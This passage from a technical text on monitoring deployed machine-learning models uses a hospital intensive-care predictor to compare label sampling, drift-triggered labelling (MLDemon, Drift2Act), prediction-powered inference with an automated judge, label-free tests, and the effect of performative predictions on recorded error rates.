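where $N$ is the number of all cases, checked or not. The table compares three ways of using 200 labels.

| Unsure / other cases checked | Raw error rate (%) | Reweighted (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 / 180, at random | 8 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 100 / 100 | 20 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 40 / 160 | 11 | 8 | 1.7 |

Checking every unsure case gives a slightly worse estimate than random sampling, because it leaves too few labels for the much larger group of confident cases. Sampling unsure cases moderately more often helps a little.

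The exact binomial bound does not apply to weighted errors. The hospital can instead bound the risk in each group with 97.5% confidence and combine the two bounds, weighted by group size. The combined bound is 14.7% for the sample with 100 cases of each kind, compared with 11.9% for 16 errors in a random sample of 200. Targeted checks may still be worthwhile for finding out why the model fails. Weighting cannot correct for cases that staff would never check, because their selection probability is zero.

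### Changes in inputs as a guide to labelling

*MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021) found that buying labels only when the inputs change is unreliable, even though inputs are free and available immediately. A hospital that followed this policy could buy labels when its patients had changed but the model's accuracy had not. It could also miss a loss of accuracy caused by real drift, which can occur without any change in the inputs. Even when the inputs do change, there may be too few cases to detect the change if each case consists of many measurements.

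The MLDemon method raises the labelling rate when inputs look unusual but never lets it fall below a set minimum. When the goal is only to check whether accuracy is above a threshold, it also requests fewer labels while the estimate is far from that threshold. Tests on eight streams of data, including emails, weather records and photographs of faces, compared MLDemon with labelling at regular intervals and with an older method that requests labels only after the inputs trigger an alarm. The tests used three measures of monitoring error.

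MLDemon had the best trade-off between labels and error in 19 of the 24 comparisons, and was never more than 18% worse than the best method. The alarm-driven method was on average 62% worse than the best. It was the best method in some comparisons where the input signal was informative, because MLDemon used labels on checks that turned out to be unnecessary. Ginart and colleagues tuned the two competing methods but used fixed settings for their own, which makes the result more convincing. However, they assumed that experts answer correctly and almost instantly.

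In the theoretical analysis of MLDemon, halving the worst-case error takes about eight times as many labels, as in the earlier calculation for a known speed of drift. Labelling at regular intervals achieves the same worst-case rate. The alarm-driven method has no useful worst-case guarantee, whichever input detector it uses.

### Drift2Act

*Drift-to-Action Controllers*, by Lamaakal and colleagues, describes Drift2Act, a system that also uses input signals to decide how many labels to request, but uses only labels to decide whether the model may keep running. Drift2Act tracks changes in the inputs and in the model's uncertainty and calibration. From these it estimates the probability that the inputs have changed, that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, that only a subgroup is affected, or that nothing has changed.

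At each step the system requests 8, 32 or 64 labels for a random sample from a window of 1,024 cases, with more labels when the signals or the last bound look worrying. It then computes an upper bound on the window risk that allows for repeated checks. If the bound is at most 20%, the model keeps predicting, and the system may recalibrate it, adapt it to recent inputs or request more labels. If the bound is higher, people take over some or all of the cases and the system schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version. Labels arrive 50 steps late, so the algorithm moves the window back. This lengthens the period between the window and the present, which the bound does not cover.

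Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act on tissue images from several hospitals, on DomainNet (pictures of objects in different styles, such as photographs and sketches) and on artificially altered photographs. The table shows the reported number of steps at which the risk was above 20%. The last column is in cost units, where one retraining counts as 12 and one label as 0.05.

| Policy | Tissue images | DomainNet | Altered photographs | Cost, tissue images |
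|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 46 | 63 | 52 | 3.2 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 14 | 10 | 41.5 |
| Adapt at every step | 3 | 6 | 4 | 58.0 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 | 11 | 8 | 18.7 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24.6 |

Comparing the last two rows suggests that the bound prevents most of the remaining unsafe steps, with a moderate additional downside. As expected, longer delays and smaller budgets made results worse. On the tissue images, recovery after a drift took 78 steps instead of 62 when the delay was doubled to 100 steps, and 86 when the budget was cut from 3,000 labels to 1,000.

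These figures are hard to reconcile with the published method. Recovery time is defined as the number of steps from the start of a drift until the risk is back within the limit. A recovery time of 62 steps should therefore mean at least 62 steps above the limit, yet the table reports none. The bound is also too wide for the system to have worked as described. By the printed formula, 64 labels with no errors give an upper bound of 31% at the first step and 45% at the thousandth, so under a 20% limit the model would never have been allowed to predict. Pooling labels from successive steps might have explained the difference, but the printed algorithm does not do this. The general design is sensible, but the reported numbers are weak evidence of how well it works.

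Lamaakal and colleagues acknowledge that a biased choice of cases weakens the guarantee. They suggest reserving a small part of the label budget for random checks and using the rest for targeted ones.

### Adding an automated judge

A small number of labels can give a more precise risk estimate if another model predicts the missing outcomes. At the hospital, a language model could read each patient's later notes and judge whether the patient needed intensive care. It makes mistakes, but staff can measure them on the patients whose true outcomes they know. This is called prediction-powered inference, and Zhang and colleagues use it to monitor deployed models.

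Let $\ell_i$ be the true loss on a case with a known outcome and $\tilde\ell_i$ the loss it would have if the judge were right. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled cases, the estimate for one period is

$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}\ell_i+\eta\Big(\frac1N\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\tilde\ell_j-\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}\tilde\ell_i\Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary error rate. The bracket is the difference between the judge's error rates on the two sets of cases, and $\eta$ is its weight. If both sets are random samples from the same population, the bracket is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as $\eta$ depends only on earlier data.

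Suppose the hospital has 200 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled cases. The version was wrong on 16 of the labelled cases, or 8%. The judge reports errors on 10% of the labelled cases and 12% of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled cases happened to be slightly easier. With $\eta=0.5$, the estimate is $8\%+0.5\times(12\%-10\%)=9\%$.

The gain in precision depends on how closely the judge's errors match the real ones. Let $p$ be the true error rate, $q$ the rate the judge reports, and $\gamma$ the covariance between the true and the judged loss. The variance of the estimate is

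$$\frac{p(1-p)+\eta^2q(1-q)-2\eta\gamma}{n}+\frac{\eta^2q(1-q)}{N}.$$

Take $p=8\%$ and $q=10\%$, and compare a judge that recognises three-quarters of the real errors with one that reports errors at random.

| Weight on the judge | Standard error, informative judge (points) | Standard error, random judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (labels only) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

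At a weight of 0.5, the informative judge makes 200 labels about as precise as 320. At a weight of 1, it brings almost no benefit, because the estimate then also takes on most of the noise from the judge's false reports. The best weight is

$$\eta^*=\frac{\gamma}{(1+n/N)\,q(1-q)},$$

which is 0.53 for the informative judge and zero for the random one. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the preceding 60 periods.

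The judge can reduce the variance without tightening the bound, because it also widens the range of the estimate. One period's estimate can lie anywhere between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, a wider range than that of the original loss. Hoeffding's bound depends on the range and not the variance, so the judge would loosen it. Zhang and colleagues use bounds that adapt to the variance, and show that the judge speeds up an alarm only if the variance falls enough to outweigh the wider range.

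Their method raises an alarm when the running risk since release passes a tolerated level, with the same guarantee on false alarms as the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Each step of the experiments supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. In the first experiment, an image classifier processed increasingly noisy pictures, and a larger classifier served as the judge. The running risk passed the tolerated level at about step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with the judge and about step 800 with labels only.

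In the second experiment, a small language model had to answer harder questions from step 200 on. Its running risk passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the judge and step 530 without it. Measured from the moment the risk became too high, the judge therefore shortened the delay by 12%, compared with 20% in the first experiment. These savings are useful but modest, given fifteen unlabelled cases for every label. Better judges shortened the delay further. The average alarm time was 509 steps with the weakest judge and 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

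The hospital could use the same estimate in an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues do this for the risk before release by pairing each labelled case with its own block of unlabelled cases and applying a betting bound. The labelled cases still have to be a random sample. If staff checked only cases that looked suspicious, the correction would measure the judge's mistakes on those cases rather than on the whole patient population.

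### Monitoring without any new labels

Schirmer and colleagues go further and use no new labels at all. Their test counts the cases about which the model is unsure, meaning those where one minus its highest predicted probability is above a threshold. For an error rate, the argument is short. Every error is a case on which the model is either unsure or sure, so

$$\text{risk}=\Pr(\text{unsure})-\Pr(\text{unsure but right})+\Pr(\text{sure but wrong}).$$

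In use, only the first probability on the right can be measured without labels. The test assumes that, on average over the time in use,

$$\Pr(\text{unsure but right})\le \Pr\nolimits_0(\text{unsure but right})+\Pr(\text{sure but wrong}),$$

where $\Pr_0$ refers to the labelled cases from before release. It follows that the running risk is at least the average share of unsure cases minus $\Pr_0(\text{unsure but right})$.

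Suppose that before release the hospital's model was unsure about 10% of patients, and unsure but right about 4% of all patients. If it is now unsure about 20%, the risk is at least 16%, provided the assumption holds. But new monitors might produce noisier readings, which make the model unsure more often without causing more errors. It might now be unsure but right about 14% of patients, and sure but wrong about 2%. The assumption then fails, because it requires the 14% figure to be at most 6%. The risk is still 8%, so the alarm would be false.

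The test can also miss real deterioration. If a new treatment changes which patients need intensive care while the inputs stay the same, the model's predictions remain uncertain for 10% of patients, so the lower bound is only 6%, whatever the true risk is. The label-free test raised no alarm during the period studied in Zhang and colleagues' noisy-picture experiment.

The assumption is weaker than requiring accurate probabilities, because uncertainty only has to separate likely errors from likely successes about as well as before. But checking the assumption requires labels from the period in which it is used. The test also gives only a lower bound on risk, so it can justify raising an alarm but not keeping a version running.

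### When predictions change outcomes

Even complete and punctual labels can be misleading if the model has influenced them. Researchers call predictions performative when they affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would need intensive care without early treatment. Version A flags 80 of them, misses the other 20 and raises 60 false alarms. It therefore makes 80 errors in 1,000 patients, a risk of 8%, when measured against what would have happened without early treatment.

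Now doctors treat the flagged patients early, and half of the 80 no longer need intensive care. The records show 40 more patients who were flagged but stayed well, and the recorded error rate is 12%. This error rate rises as the treatment helps more patients. A retrained version could learn from these records that such patients are low-risk.

Comparisons between versions are distorted too. Version B runs in shadow on the same patients and raises the same false alarms as A, but it flags only 40 of the 80 patients whom A correctly flags. The treatment works equally well for the 40 that B flags and the 40 it misses.

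| | Version A | Version B in shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Patients missed | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 60 | 60 |
| Error rate without early treatment (%) | 8 | 12 |
| Recorded error rate if treatment helps half (%) | 12 | 12 |
| Recorded error rate if treatment helps three-quarters (%) | 14 | 12 |

Version B misses three times as many patients as version A, but scores as well or better in the records. When A's alert leads to a treatment that works, B's prediction that the patient would stay well is counted as correct. Scoring both versions on the same cases does not remove this bias, because A's alerts influenced all the outcomes.

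Lenders have a related problem, since they never see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose version A grants 800 loans and 5% of the borrowers default. Version B would also grant 800, but 100 of them would go to people whom A refused. Of the 700 borrowers whom both versions accept, 28 default, or 4%. B's overall default rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 16%, depending on how many of the other 100 would default. Reweighting cannot supply the missing outcomes, because A's policy gave those applicants no chance of a loan.

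### Random holdouts and limits on influence

A lender can obtain the missing outcomes by granting loans to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, and giving their outcomes more weight. It has to accept some extra defaults to do this. The hospital can likewise hide the model's alerts for a random share of patients. The model doesn't affect these patients' outcomes, so the error rates of both versions can be compared on them.

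Such holdouts are small. If the hospital hid alerts for a tenth of its patients, it would get 20 of its 200 weekly labels from them, or 80 in four weeks. With 6 errors among those 80, the bound on current risk would be 15.5%. Hiding alerts may also be unethical if doctors already have good evidence that they help.

Another design randomly assigns each patient to alerts from A or B and compares the share of each group that ends up in intensive care. If treatment keeps half of the correctly flagged patients out of intensive care, 6% would need intensive care under A and 8% under B. This measures the outcome the hospital cares about, and no patient goes without alerts. But it can't show what each version's error rate would be if no patients were treated, and detecting a difference of two percentage points takes many patients.

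Even with a randomised holdout, the model can influence the care of holdout patients, because doctors who see A's alerts for other patients may become more watchful with everyone. The holdout results also reflect the treatment and staff of the period when they were collected, so they become outdated like any other monitoring data.

Without a holdout, the hospital can try to limit how much influence the model has. If alerts change the outcomes of at most 4% of patients, the recorded error rate and the rate without early treatment can differ by at most four points. In the example, A's alerts changed 40 outcomes in 1,000 and raised the error rate by the full four points, from 8% without early treatment to the recorded 12%. But the hospital would know only the recorded 12%, so its upper limit for the rate without early treatment would be 16%, before accounting for sampling error and drift. The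 four-point allowance is valid but very cautious, because it ignores whether alerts raise or lower the recorded error rate.

*Performative Risk Control* (2025) also relies on a limit on how strongly a model's decisions can change the population. Such limits are most useful for small changes. Suppose the hospital lowers its alarm threshold slightly and can justify claiming that this changes the outcomes of at most 0.5% of patients. To bound the recorded error rate at the new threshold, it can score the old cases at that threshold, compute the usual bound, and add 0.5 percentage points. After ten such steps without new data, the allowance would be five percentage points, so the hospital should collect new outcomes after each step.

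A limit on influence is an assumption, like the limit on drift. The records of a single version cannot confirm it, because they don't include what would have happened to the same patients under another version. A randomised holdout can estimate the influence of the present alerts, but a redesigned version that leads doctors to choose different treatments would need a new estimate.
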